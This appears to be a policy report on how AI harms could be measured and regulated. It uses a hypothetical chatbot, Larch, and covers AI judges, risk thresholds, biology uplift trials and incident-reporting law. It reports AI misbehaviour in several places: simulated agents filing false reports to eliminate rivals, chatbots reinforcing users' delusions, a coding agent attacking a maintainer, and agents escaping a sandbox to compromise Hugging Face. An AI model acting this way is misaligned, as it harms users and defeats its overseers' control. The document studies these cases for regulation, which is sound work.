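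The content of the requests explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2%, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. People with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ratings, and men, liberals and more educated people lower ones. Li and colleagues treat these patterns as evidence that disagreement is informative, not just noise. The small percentages support the more limited conclusion that a regulator should recruit a varied panel but can't predict most individual ratings from the raters' backgrounds.

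The raters also gave more weight to immediate, tangible dangers than to psychological or social harms. If a law used a single scale and applied only to scores above 70, it might cover a request for help with a burglary but not a request for help humiliating a colleague. Separate thresholds for physical and social harms would avoid this.

A regulator can learn more from its raters by also asking how they think other people would react. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) asked people how harmful or offensive they found an AI-generated image and, separately, how harmful or offensive others would find it. The second question comes closer to measuring a social norm, since norms depend partly on what people think others expect. For example, someone who enjoys jokes about weight may still know that most of his colleagues don't.

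The regulator must then decide how many raters have to object. Requiring 80% of a panel to object would protect Larch's developer from unusual sensitivities, but would miss an insult that only members of a small religious group recognise. For content aimed at a particular group, it would make more sense to ask members of that group and report their ratings separately. The developer would then need to know in advance which groups the regulator would consult.

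### AI models as judges

People can't read millions of conversations, so any large count depends on AI models doing most of the labelling. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model could reproduce people's judgements. They built a browser extension that warns users when a chatbot's answer shows one of 14 problems. Several of these problems, including flattery, pretending to have human feelings and helping with impersonation, concern social norms.

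The researchers labelled 100 conversations and found at least one problem in 48. A model agreed with them on whether a conversation had a problem 75% of the time, and another person, working independently, agreed 71% of the time. The model named exactly the same problems as the researchers in 51% of the conversations, and the person did so in 45%. The person did slightly better on a stricter measure of agreement about categories. The comparison slightly favours the model because the researchers tried ten sets of instructions on these conversations and reported the best one.

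A regulator could fairly conclude that a model is about as good as one extra person at this kind of labelling, but that isn't very good, since always answering "no problem" would have been right 52% of the time. A company accused based on such labels could easily find a reasonable person who disagreed with many of them.

The same study tested a judge like this on ordinary conversations. Over two weeks, 45 people used ChatGPT or Claude with the extension installed, and it flagged about 43% of 6,674 responses. More than 90% of the flags were for low-severity problems. Users found 67% of the warnings they rated helpful. That share was 80% for warnings about overconfidence but only 42% for warnings about a chatbot acting human.

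Models can also be adapted to individual raters. Li and colleagues found that this significantly improved safety models' predictions of harm ratings, though the predictions were still far from perfect. Future models will probably predict people's reactions better than any current model does.

Even perfect predictions of people's reactions would not settle which norms legislators should enforce. A model could accurately predict which women a community would condemn for "shaming" their families, but that would not justify helping to enforce the community's norm. The low rating for warnings about chatbots acting human is a milder example. Users may find these warnings unhelpful because they already know they are talking to a machine, but a lonely or confused user may need the reminder most. California's disclosure rule for companion chatbots applies whether or not most users find it helpful.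 Legislators can use predictions to anticipate how people would react to a rule, but they need other reasons to adopt it, such as the victim's lack of consent.

### Judging norms among AI agents

Breaches are harder to count when the parties being measured can influence the count. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated groups of AI agents that competed as social media marketers, chatbot services or fishing companies sharing a lake. They gave each group written norms adapted from Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's usage rules and a United Nations code on responsible fishing. Half the agents in each group were "bad", meaning the researchers had either trained them on harmful material unrelated to the simulation, such as bad medical advice, or told them to win at all costs.

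An AI judge read each agent's last three rounds of activity and scored them 0 for no violation, 0.5 if it was uncertain and 1 for a clear violation. Only scores of 1 counted as violations. Ye and Steinhardt compared its verdicts with those of a more expensive AI judge, and the two agreed on 81% to 89% of agents, depending on the simulation. The more expensive judge confirmed 88% to 97% of the violators the cheaper one identified, but the cheaper one missed 20% to 24% of the violators the more expensive one found. The reported violation rates are therefore probably too low, although two models can share the same mistakes.

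The agents could report each other for breaking norms. Under the simplest system, any reported agent was removed from the game, and many bad agents filed false reports against their competitors. One explained that "it's always good to eliminate competition". When the bad agents were those trained on harmful material, this system removed good marketers and chatbots nearly as fast as bad ones.

Having a small AI model check each report before any agent was removed helped, but agents could keep filing false reports without penalty. Removing reporters after one rejected report punished good agents for honest mistakes. The most reliable system gave each agent a reputation score and gave less weight to reports from agents with low scores. Every agent started at 2/3, and a confirmed report raised the score only to 3/4. With a penalty factor of three, a false report lowered it to 1/3 and a second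 lowered it to 1/6. This system came first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent.

Larch's competitors could abuse a legal trigger in the same way if it depended on the number of complaints. A regulator could check complaints before counting them and give less weight to companies that repeatedly file false ones. But it should be more careful about doing this to individuals, because a woman who wrongly reports two images and then finds a fake image of herself still needs the regulator to look at it.

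### China's pass marks

China already uses numerical tests for compliance with its content rules. Its national standard for generative AI services, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "core socialist values", such as harming the national image
- nine kinds of discrimination
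- five commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, including defamation and unauthorised use of a person's likeness
- inaccurate or unhelpful answers from services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information

The standard's reference methods require a provider to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all 31 risks, and to update it at least once a month. People check the model's answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random, and keyword filters or classification models check the answers to another random draw of at least 1,000. In both checks, at least 90% of answers must be free of all the listed risks.

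Two smaller banks, each with at least 500 questions, test whether the model refuses the right requests. Testers draw at least 300 from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and culture. This limits how far Larch's developer could make Larch avoid sensitive subjects such as the one-child policy, although a vague answer might not count as a refusal.

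Testing a model on both harmful requests and questions it should answer makes it harder for the model to score well just by refusing. A model that refused everything would produce no harmful content, but it would fail the second test.

The 90% pass mark has a serious weakness because it combines all 31 risks. A bank of 2,000 questions may contain as few as 20, or 1%, about the unauthorised use of someone's likeness. Larch could produce a fake picture of a classmate every time a tester asked and lose only about one percentage point. A separate pass mark for each risk would solve this, but it would need more questions, because a sample of 1,000 is likely to include only about ten on likeness, too few to reveal much about a rare failure.

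The scores also don't establish what counts as a violation, because the State Administration for Market Regulation leaves providers to draw up the criteria for identifying each risk. Two companies could both score 92% while interpreting the rule differently. Their scores would be comparable only if they used the same questions and the same judges.

### When most flags are false

The errors of an AI judge matter much more when breaches are rare. Suppose Larch has 1 million conversations in a week and tries to make the user feel guilty about leaving in 1,000 of them. A judge detects 90% of these breaches and wrongly flags 2% of the other conversations. These numbers are invented, but the judge is fairly accurate by the standards of the studies above.

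| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real breach | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| No breach | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| Total | 20,880 | 979,120 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 20,880 flags, or about 4%, are correct because of the base-rate problem. The judge rarely flags a harmless conversation, but there are 999 harmless conversations for every breach, so even a small error rate produces far more false flags than true ones.

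A judge can therefore do very well in a test and badly in ordinary use. In the marketing simulation, 94% of the agents that Ye and Steinhardt's judge flagged had broken a norm, according to the more expensive model. That figure was high partly because 38% of all the agents in the simulation had broken one. The judge detected 76% of the violators and wrongly flagged 3% of the other agents. With the same error rates, only about 2% of its flags would be right in Larch's million conversations, where violations are much rarer.

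A law that imposed a fine for every flag, or suspended Larch after 10,000 flags, would mostly punish the judge's mistakes. People could review the flags first, but at five minutes each, reviewing 20,880 would take 1,740 hours, enough work for more than 40 full-time reviewers every week. A second AI judge could reduce the number of flags to review. If it were equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, about two-thirds of the conversations flagged by both judges would contain real breaches. But their mistakes may well be related, since both could misclassify the same ambiguous joke.

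If a regulator only wants to estimate the total number of breaches, it can correct for false alarms without reviewing every flag. It subtracts the false-alarm rate from the share of conversations flagged and divides the result by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate:

(2.088% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%) = 0.1%

That gives the correct answer of 1,000 breaches. But if the false-alarm rate is actually 2.1% and the regulator still assumes 2%, the estimate rises to about 2,100. Measuring the rate precisely enough to avoid this error would take tens of thousands of harmless conversations with reliable human labels, and people disagree about which conversations are harmless.

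Controlled tests avoid much of the problem because breaches are more common in them. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 conversations in which a child says goodnight, and Larch sulks in 300. The same judge would correctly flag 270 of those 300 and wrongly flag 14 others, so 95% of its flags would be right. Reviewing all 284 flags would take one person about three days.

A law could require a developer to fix its model when such a test shows breaches above a set rate, for example if a chatbot sulks in more than 5% of standard conversations. The threshold has to allow for the judge's mistakes, because a chatbot that never sulked would still score about 2% if nobody reviewed the flags. The test measures how Larch tends to behave, not how many children it has upset, so a claim for damages would still need evidence from a real conversation. A complaint from the child's parents is a better starting point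 for finding that evidence than a random sample of conversations, because breaches are probably far more common in the ones people complain about.

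## Can danger to body and mind be measured?

Burns and deaths are easier to recognise than a chatbot's attempt to make a child feel guilty, and hospitals already count them. But most frontier AI laws also cover injuries that haven't happened yet, which nobody can count. Psychological injury is hard to measure even after it has happened, because much of the evidence is in private conversations that don't show what caused the injury.

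### Probability and severity

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Suppose Larch controls the gas networks of many cities, and engineers estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that it will cause an explosion that kills 1,000 people. Multiplying the two numbers gives the expected deaths:

1/10,000 × 1,000 = 0.1 deaths a year

A minor fault that kills one person every ten years can have the same expected deaths as a rare explosion that kills many, but most people would fear the explosion more. Regulators in many industries therefore set one limit for the death of an individual and another for accidents that kill many people. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that many regulators agree on a limit of one in a million a year for an individual's death. They differ much more over large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000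 people, the highest probability they accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year.

An error in the estimate can change how a risk is classed under British limits for transporting dangerous substances. For 1,000 deaths, the limits class a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and 1 in a million as acceptable. In many industries, a company whose risk falls between two such limits must keep reducing it until the cost becomes "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. The table applies that scheme to Larch.

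| Yearly chance of the explosion | Expected deaths a year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | Unacceptable |
| 1 in 10,000 (the engineers' estimate) | 0.1 | Unacceptable, exactly at the limit |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | Allowed if the developer reduces the risk as far as is reasonable |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 | Acceptable |

If the engineers have overestimated the probability of an explosion tenfold, Larch can keep running. Ten years of operation are unlikely to reveal the error, because the chance of no explosion in that time is about 99.9% if the engineers are right and 99.99% if the true probability is ten times lower.

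The error would make no difference under the Swiss limits for tunnels and fixed installations, where one in a billion is unacceptable for the same number of deaths. The engineers' estimate is 100,000 times higher. An estimate therefore needs to be more precise the closer it is to the limit.

### Risk thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung want AI developers and regulators to set limits like these, which they call risk thresholds. A threshold might be that a model must not raise the yearly probability of a cyberattack larger than a certain size by more than a stated amount. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but the companies that had already published thresholds had defined them by what a model can do.

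A company could estimate a model's risk before release and compare it directly with the risk threshold, as companies in other industries do. Koessler and colleagues think AI risk estimates are too unreliable for this comparison to settle the release decision. They recommend using the risk threshold mainly to choose a capability threshold. Suppose a regulator decides that no model may add more than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. Experts then work out how a model could contribute to such an attack, and how much it would have to help a novice before the added risk passed the limit. Larch's developer tests whether Larch can give that much help. If it can, the developer must add safeguards before release.

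This method lets a company compare different kinds of danger. Without a common unit such as expected deaths, the company might spend heavily on preventing cyberattacks and neglect a greater biological risk. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate.

The threshold needs to specify which risks it covers and over what period. American regulators used to set separate risk limits for explosive debris, toxic release and blast from a rocket launch, each at 30 in a million. They later replaced these with a single combined limit of 100 in a million, which allows roughly the same total risk. If an AI law sets separate limits for many kinds of attack, each limit has to be strict or the total risk could become large. A limit that covers only 12 months could miss a weapon that takes several years to develop.

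The regulator must also decide whether to count all the risk or only what the model adds. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to count only the added risk where the danger already exists, as with cyberattacks. They would state it as an absolute number, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

The main objection is that nobody can estimate these risks well. There are few past incidents to learn from, and no one group has all the relevant knowledge. Larch's developer knows what Larch can do, while intelligence agencies know more about who might want to misuse it. Koessler and colleagues accept this objection and suggest collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm. Until the estimates improve, they would use risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. A capability threshold based on these estimates still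 carries their errors. If the experts underestimate tenfold how much a certain level of help adds to the risk, the capability threshold will be too lenient, even if every later test is accurate. The advantage is that outsiders have time to examine the estimate before a release depends on it.

Critics also compare AI models to electricity, which has countless uses that no supplier could foresee or prevent. Koessler and colleagues reply that criminal and civil law already face this problem and don't hold people responsible for everything they cause. A regulator can limit the threshold to certain effects, especially large-scale harm from single events for which no other company could be held accountable.

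Companies would have a reason to produce low estimates. A regulator could check the estimates, require outside assessors, or have different people judge each stage of an attack so that no one controls the final number. But if the people judging separate stages err in the same direction, their errors multiply. If an attack has five stages and each assessor gives half the true probability, the combined estimate is 1/32 of the true probability.

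The last objection is that a risk threshold puts a number on acceptable deaths. Someone has to decide how much a life is worth and whether a model's benefits to medicine justify a slightly higher risk of a catastrophe. Koessler and colleagues answer that companies already make this choice, without stating it, whenever they release a model. This is a convincing argument for openness, but it doesn't help the regulator choose the number.

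### What a safety test measures

A capability threshold can limit risk only if the test measures the capability that creates the risk. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it claims to measure. A test also needs reliability, meaning consistent results. If Larch scores 80% on a biology exam every time and in every laboratory, the exam is reliable. But if the exam covers only textbook facts, the score may reveal little about whether Larch could help someone make a pathogen.

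In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that developers should borrow measurement modelling, a method from the social sciences. A measurement model describes how something nobody can observe relates to things people can. For example, a criminologist can't observe a prisoner's risk of reoffending but can estimate it from criminal history and drug use. Whoever builds the model has to specify how much each factor counts, so other people can dispute it.

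Kasirzadeh applies this method to the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since replaced. The policy assigned models to "AI Safety Levels", with stricter precautions at each higher level. She treats the levels as a measurement of catastrophic risk, based on capability tests, the circumstances in which people use the model, and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. She asks whether a higher level means a higher risk, and whether two evaluators would put the same model at the same level.

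She found reasons to doubt both. The policy assessed each model separately, although an attacker might combine several models that are safe individually. Red-teaming depends on the testers' skill and creativity, so a real attacker may think of something they didn't. The levels above the third had no concrete definition yet. The policy defined a catastrophe by examples such as thousands of deaths, without rigorously justifying the figures, and a company could argue for a higher figure to get its model into a lower level.

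When the evidence is weak, Kasirzadeh says developers should assume the higher level, test for longer and release in stages. She also suggests building simulators to predict how models might interact, but warns against relying on them alone because their results might not hold in the real world.

Measurement modelling makes assumptions explicit, but it doesn't provide missing evidence. The criminologist can wait five years to see which prisoners reoffend. Larch's developer can't and shouldn't check a prediction about pandemics by waiting for one to happen. But researchers can test parts of the prediction, such as whether a model with extensive knowledge of biology makes an untrained person better at laboratory work.

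### From test scores to the laboratory

By 2025 the best models were beating biologists on many written tests. One of these, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Leading experts averaged 22% on parts of it, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, and recent models scored between 55% and 61% on their own.

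Novices also do much better on computer-based biology tasks when they can use a model. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices who could use models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of tasks relevant to biological weapons. Those with models were about four times as accurate. They beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, although the models often did better alone than when novices used them.

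Laboratory work also requires steady hands and the ability to recognize healthy cells. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help with these skills. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

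For eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that resembled steps in making a virus. They had goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Only 4 of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the difference could easily be chance. The group with models did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

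Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to AI models makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI models reducing success by about a quarter or more than doubling it. People with AI models also tended to get further before failing. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people with AI models than without them reached the step.

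The trial is good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. The researchers chose the number of participants expecting 18.8% of the internet group to finish the core tasks. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

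Three measures of how much models help novices therefore give very different answers:

| What the novices had to do | With models, compared with the internet alone | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Answer biology questions on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) | Zhang and colleagues |
| Write workable instructions for recreating a virus | Almost 5 times as likely | UK AI Security Institute |
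| Do the laboratory work | About 1.4 times as likely to succeed (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) | Hong and colleagues |

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports the middle figure, which comes from a government research body. The three studies used different tasks and people, so the differences between their results are not exact measurements. But a regulator who assumed that a fourfold improvement on a computer meant a fourfold improvement in the laboratory would probably have overestimated the danger in 2025.

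The gap has two main explanations. One is that laboratory skill is hard to learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. The other is that the models gave bad advice and novices couldn't tell. Joe Torres, who worked on the trial, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

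Deciding between these explanations matters because newer models may stop giving bad advice before they can teach manual skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) used the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts to re-examine a planning step in one of the core tasks, a step that could be done entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the group with models as getting past this step. By the new count, only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them completed the task.

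Poor hands-on skill may therefore have held the novices back less than the original figures suggested. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes found in the reanalysis. But a reanalysis can't rule out that people who planned badly would have failed at the lab work anyway. Rodriguez and colleagues describe trials with more advanced models as future work.

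Such trials are slow. A member of the trial team, in a post for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), said the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The post proposes a trial about every six months, with quicker written tests for each model in between. That schedule depends on the developer being able to tighten safeguards if a trial reveals a danger, so it wouldn't work for a model that anyone can download and keep.

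A trial also doesn't measure the probability of an attack, which is the number needed for a risk threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes an attempt to estimate that probability from trial results. Forecasters predicted that if a repeat of the trial found that models made novices five times as successful, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, for example, would become 1 in 5,000.

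This is the kind of link between tests and risk that Koessler and colleagues wanted, but it depends on judgement. The forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's answers, but the estimates may not have become more accurate. Before seeing the results, the experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the group with access to models would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure.

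### Worse off than without the system

The laboratory trial needed a group without models because harm and help are comparisons. A patient who dies after following Larch's advice may have been dying anyway. On a counterfactual definition, a system harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. In a simplified version of the formula that Richens, Beard and Thompson proposed in *Counterfactual Harm* (2022), where A is how well off a person actually is and W is how well off the same person would have been without the system:

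harm = the larger of (W − A) and 0

Nobody can observe W, so the full formula averages over the outcomes that might have happened without the system, weighting each by its probability given what did happen. The zero keeps one person's benefit from cancelling another's injury.

An example adapted from theirs shows why that matters. Suppose half of all patients with a certain disease recover without treatment, and Larch can recommend one of two drugs. Out of 100 patients, the first drug cures 60 and does nothing for the other 40, of whom 20 recover anyway. The second cures 80 and kills 20 through an allergic reaction. Either way, 80 patients live, so a regulator who compared only survival rates would see no difference. But about 10 of the 20 people the second drug kills would have survived without it. If a life counts as 1, the first drug does no harm and the second does 10 units of harm.

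Lawyers use a similar comparison in the "but for" test, which asks whether the injury would have happened without the defendant's act. Koessler and colleagues suggest the test as a minimum for risk thresholds. The policy Kasirzadeh analysed also used it, covering only devastation that a model directly caused and that would not have occurred without the model.

The test fails when a second cause would have produced the same harm without the first. Suppose Larch orders a fatal dose of a heart drug and the dose kills the patient. An older program in the same hospital had the same fault and would have ordered the same dose five minutes later if Larch had not. The patient would have died even without Larch, so the test wrongly finds that Larch did not cause the death. The simple formula also gives zero, because the patient would have been no better off.

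Beckers, Chockler and Halpern deal with such cases in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022). Their method lets an investigator hold some facts as they were while changing others. The older program's dose never reached the patient, so the investigator keeps that fact fixed and removes only Larch's dose. The patient then lives, which makes Larch's dose a cause of his death. They also compare the outcome with a default, meaning how well off the person should normally have been. For this patient, the default could be his condition after a correct dose. The method gives the right answer here, but people can disagree about which facts to hold fixed and what the default should be.

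Competition between developers creates the same problem on a larger scale. If Larch helps a terrorist, its developer could argue that Larch made no difference because a rival's model would have given the same help, and the rival could make the same argument about Larch. Koessler and colleagues see a similar danger in deciding which existing risks to subtract when measuring the risk from a model. If each company counts the models it expects from competitors as part of the existing risk, each may act recklessly because it expects the others to. A law can avoid this by using a test of whether a model contributed to the harm, as California's definition of catastrophic risk does, though someone then has to decide how large a contribution counts.

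### Distress in chat logs

Psychological harm requires the same comparison, but the best-known figures have no comparison group. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT's users show signs of serious distress, in a post called *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. It treated two of the conditions separately:

- About 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.
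- About 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent.

That month, OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, so the percentages correspond to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These figures can't be added together because someone can belong to both groups.

OpenAI cautioned that small changes in method can greatly alter figures this low. The base-rate problem explains why. If a detector wrongly flagged just 0.1% of healthy users, those false positives would outnumber the people OpenAI estimated to show signs of psychosis or mania. The detector may also lack construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what it is supposed to. It might flag a novelist who asks for a monologue by a manic character but miss a man who calmly explains that his family is plotting against him.

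OpenAI also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to assess more than 1,800 of its models' responses in serious mental health conversations. The clinicians agreed between 71% and 77% of the time. They were judging whether the chatbot had responded well, not whether the user was ill, so their agreement can't confirm the two percentages. Their disagreements do suggest that if a law required "clinically appropriate" answers, even clinicians would dispute many cases.

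In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated method that protects privacy to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort users' picture of reality, lead them to value judgements that weren't really their own, or get them to act against their own values.

Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though the rate was higher when people discussed personal subjects such as relationships. In some severe cases, Claude emphatically agreed with a user who believed that other people were persecuting him, much as the chatbot did with the lonely man it turned against his family. Such conversations became more common over the period studied. Users also tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential, so a company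 that trains its model to please users might make the problem worse.

These rates can't be compared with OpenAI's. OpenAI counted people who showed symptoms in a given week, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations that posed a risk. One person may have dozens of conversations, and a conversation that poses a severe risk may not harm the user.

Neither study can show that a chatbot made anyone ill. People who are already unwell may turn to a chatbot because it is free, private and available at any hour. In that case, OpenAI's figures would be high even if ChatGPT helped most of them. The logs also cover only the conversations themselves. They don't record whether the lonely man slept that night or kept his job, or what would have happened if he had spent those months on an internet forum where people shared his suspicions.

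Regulators could learn more from an experiment. Giving vulnerable people a chatbot designed to feed their delusions would be unethical, but a company could introduce a new safeguard for a random half of its users first and compare the two groups. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a standard calculation shows that the company would need about 67,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a safeguard that halves that rate. That is far more than any laboratory trial could recruit, but fewer than one in 5,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users in late 2025.

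The experiment would still measure signs in conversations, so researchers would have to ask some participants for interviews or medical records to find out about injuries. People in the middle of a psychotic episode may be the least likely to agree. A result for the whole group could show that the safeguard prevents some breakdowns, but to decide whether it would have prevented the lonely man's breakdown, a court would still need his medical history, his messages and the accounts of people who knew him.

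## Why do harm triggers miss serious incidents?

A regulator would probably never learn of the lonely man's breakdown. The chatbot's developer has his messages but doesn't know that he stopped sleeping and lost his job, and the doctor who knows he is ill may never see the messages. The EU's AI Act requires frontier developers to report serious harm to a person's health, but they can't report harm they have no way of discovering.

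*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré et al., 2026) describes a "detection asymmetry": for most kinds of AI incident, developers see the warning signs first but have the least reason to report them, while the people who could assess the harm can't see what led to it. The paper uses this to argue for mandatory reporting. But a duty that begins only after someone has confirmed an injury would still miss serious incidents in which no one has done so.

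### Eight criteria and ten incidents

To find out which incidents a reporting scheme would catch, the researchers built one from existing AI laws and from rules in fields such as health and finance. The scheme determines whether an incident needs an international response. The result is "escalate" if countries need to coordinate, "alert" if they should share information or offer help, and "discard" if neither is necessary. An assessor works through eight criteria:

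1. Causation: did an AI system help cause the incident?
2. Scope: do existing laws exclude it, for example because it is military?
3. Immediate escalation: did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it?
4. Pattern: does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor judges them together.
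5. Harm: has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and is it severe (level 4) or catastrophic (level 5)?
6. Spread: does containing the incident require several countries to act?
7. Irreversibility: has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Near miss: did a narrow escape reveal a fault that other systems or countries may share?

An incident that meets the third criterion escalates even if no one has been hurt. Severe harm that spreads across borders also escalates, and a revealing near miss leads to an alert. Gomez and colleagues applied the scheme to ten documented incidents.

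| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against critical infrastructure | Escalate |
| Grok users made sexual deepfakes on a large scale | Escalate |
| Many chatbot users showed signs of psychological harm | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI-generated news | Escalate |
| A network of websites planted Russian propaganda in AI training data | Escalate |
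| Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

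Five incidents were escalated, two led to alerts and three were discarded, although the discarded ones were serious. Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part in the ricin plot, and existing laws exclude military uses. In the school shooting, OpenAI's systems had allegedly flagged the user's violent conversations, but the AI did not cause the attack. A scheme that starts with causation does not cover a company's failure to pass on a warning.

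These results can't show what share of serious incidents the current laws miss. Gomez and colleagues chose the ten incidents to cover different kinds of risk, and they tested their own scheme instead of the EU's act or California's SB 53. They then used the problems they had applying it to look for weaknesses in the laws as of April 2026. The results also depend on the assessors' judgement. The coding agent incident led only to an alert, but another assessor might decide that the developer had lost control of the agent, which would mean immediate escalation.

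The researchers found four weaknesses in the laws: they mostly require confirmed harm, treat each event separately, use some terms that cannot be tested in practice, and have no way to handle ongoing harms with no clear beginning or end.

### When harm comes too late or not at all

Suppose Larch gives a stranger workable instructions for making a nerve agent, and its developer finds the conversation the next morning. The developer doesn't know who the stranger is or whether he has made anything. If he has, people may die somewhere the developer can't observe.

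Gomez and colleagues would require a report before any harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the resulting harm. Larch's nerve agent instructions meet all three conditions. The researchers found that only one event listed in the EU's act and SB 53, a model's deception of its developer, clearly required a report without confirmed harm.

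The best-known test of these laws came in July 2026, after the study. OpenAI was evaluating how well its AI agents could attack computer systems when the agents escaped their isolated test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. The break-in caused no physical damage.

### The Hugging Face incident under EU law

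OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the break-in, but it is less clear whether the law required this. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, goes through the four outcomes that make an incident serious. Nobody's health suffered, Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure under EU law, and the public record shows no sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. The fourth outcome is serious harm to property. For AI systems, "property" seems to mean physical objects, so a compromised server that still works might not count as harmed property.

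The mismatch arose because the act's drafters began with AI systems that have a specific purpose, such as programs that screen job applicants. They added the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared but did not adapt the definition of a serious incident.

The European Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that extend the term to "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure". One of the Commission's examples is a model that copies its own weights out of a secure environment, so LawAI reasons that the phrase covers breaches caused by a model as well as attacks on one. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, supports this reading because it requires a report if a model's involvement leads directly or indirectly to a serious cybersecurity breach.

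Neither document binds the courts, and the Code is voluntary. But the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so a developer that ignores its interpretation takes a risk. A judge might also agree with the Commission, because EU courts interpret a provision by its purpose and context as well as its wording. The purpose of these reports is to tell regulators about risks that only the developer can see.

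Even on that reading, the act covers only models on the EU market. The model most responsible for the break-in was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. LawAI thinks the incident still falls under the act because agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, also took part. A report about Sol would then have to include the internal model's role. If only internal models had been involved, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument for not reporting the incident.

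### The same incident in California

California officials said the break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from a research organisation. Each of SB 53's four critical safety incidents has a condition that the break-in failed or might have failed:

- Nobody stole or changed a frontier model's weights, as far as the public record shows.
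- The agents carried out a cyberattack, which is on the law's list of dangerous conduct, but the harm was far below 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.
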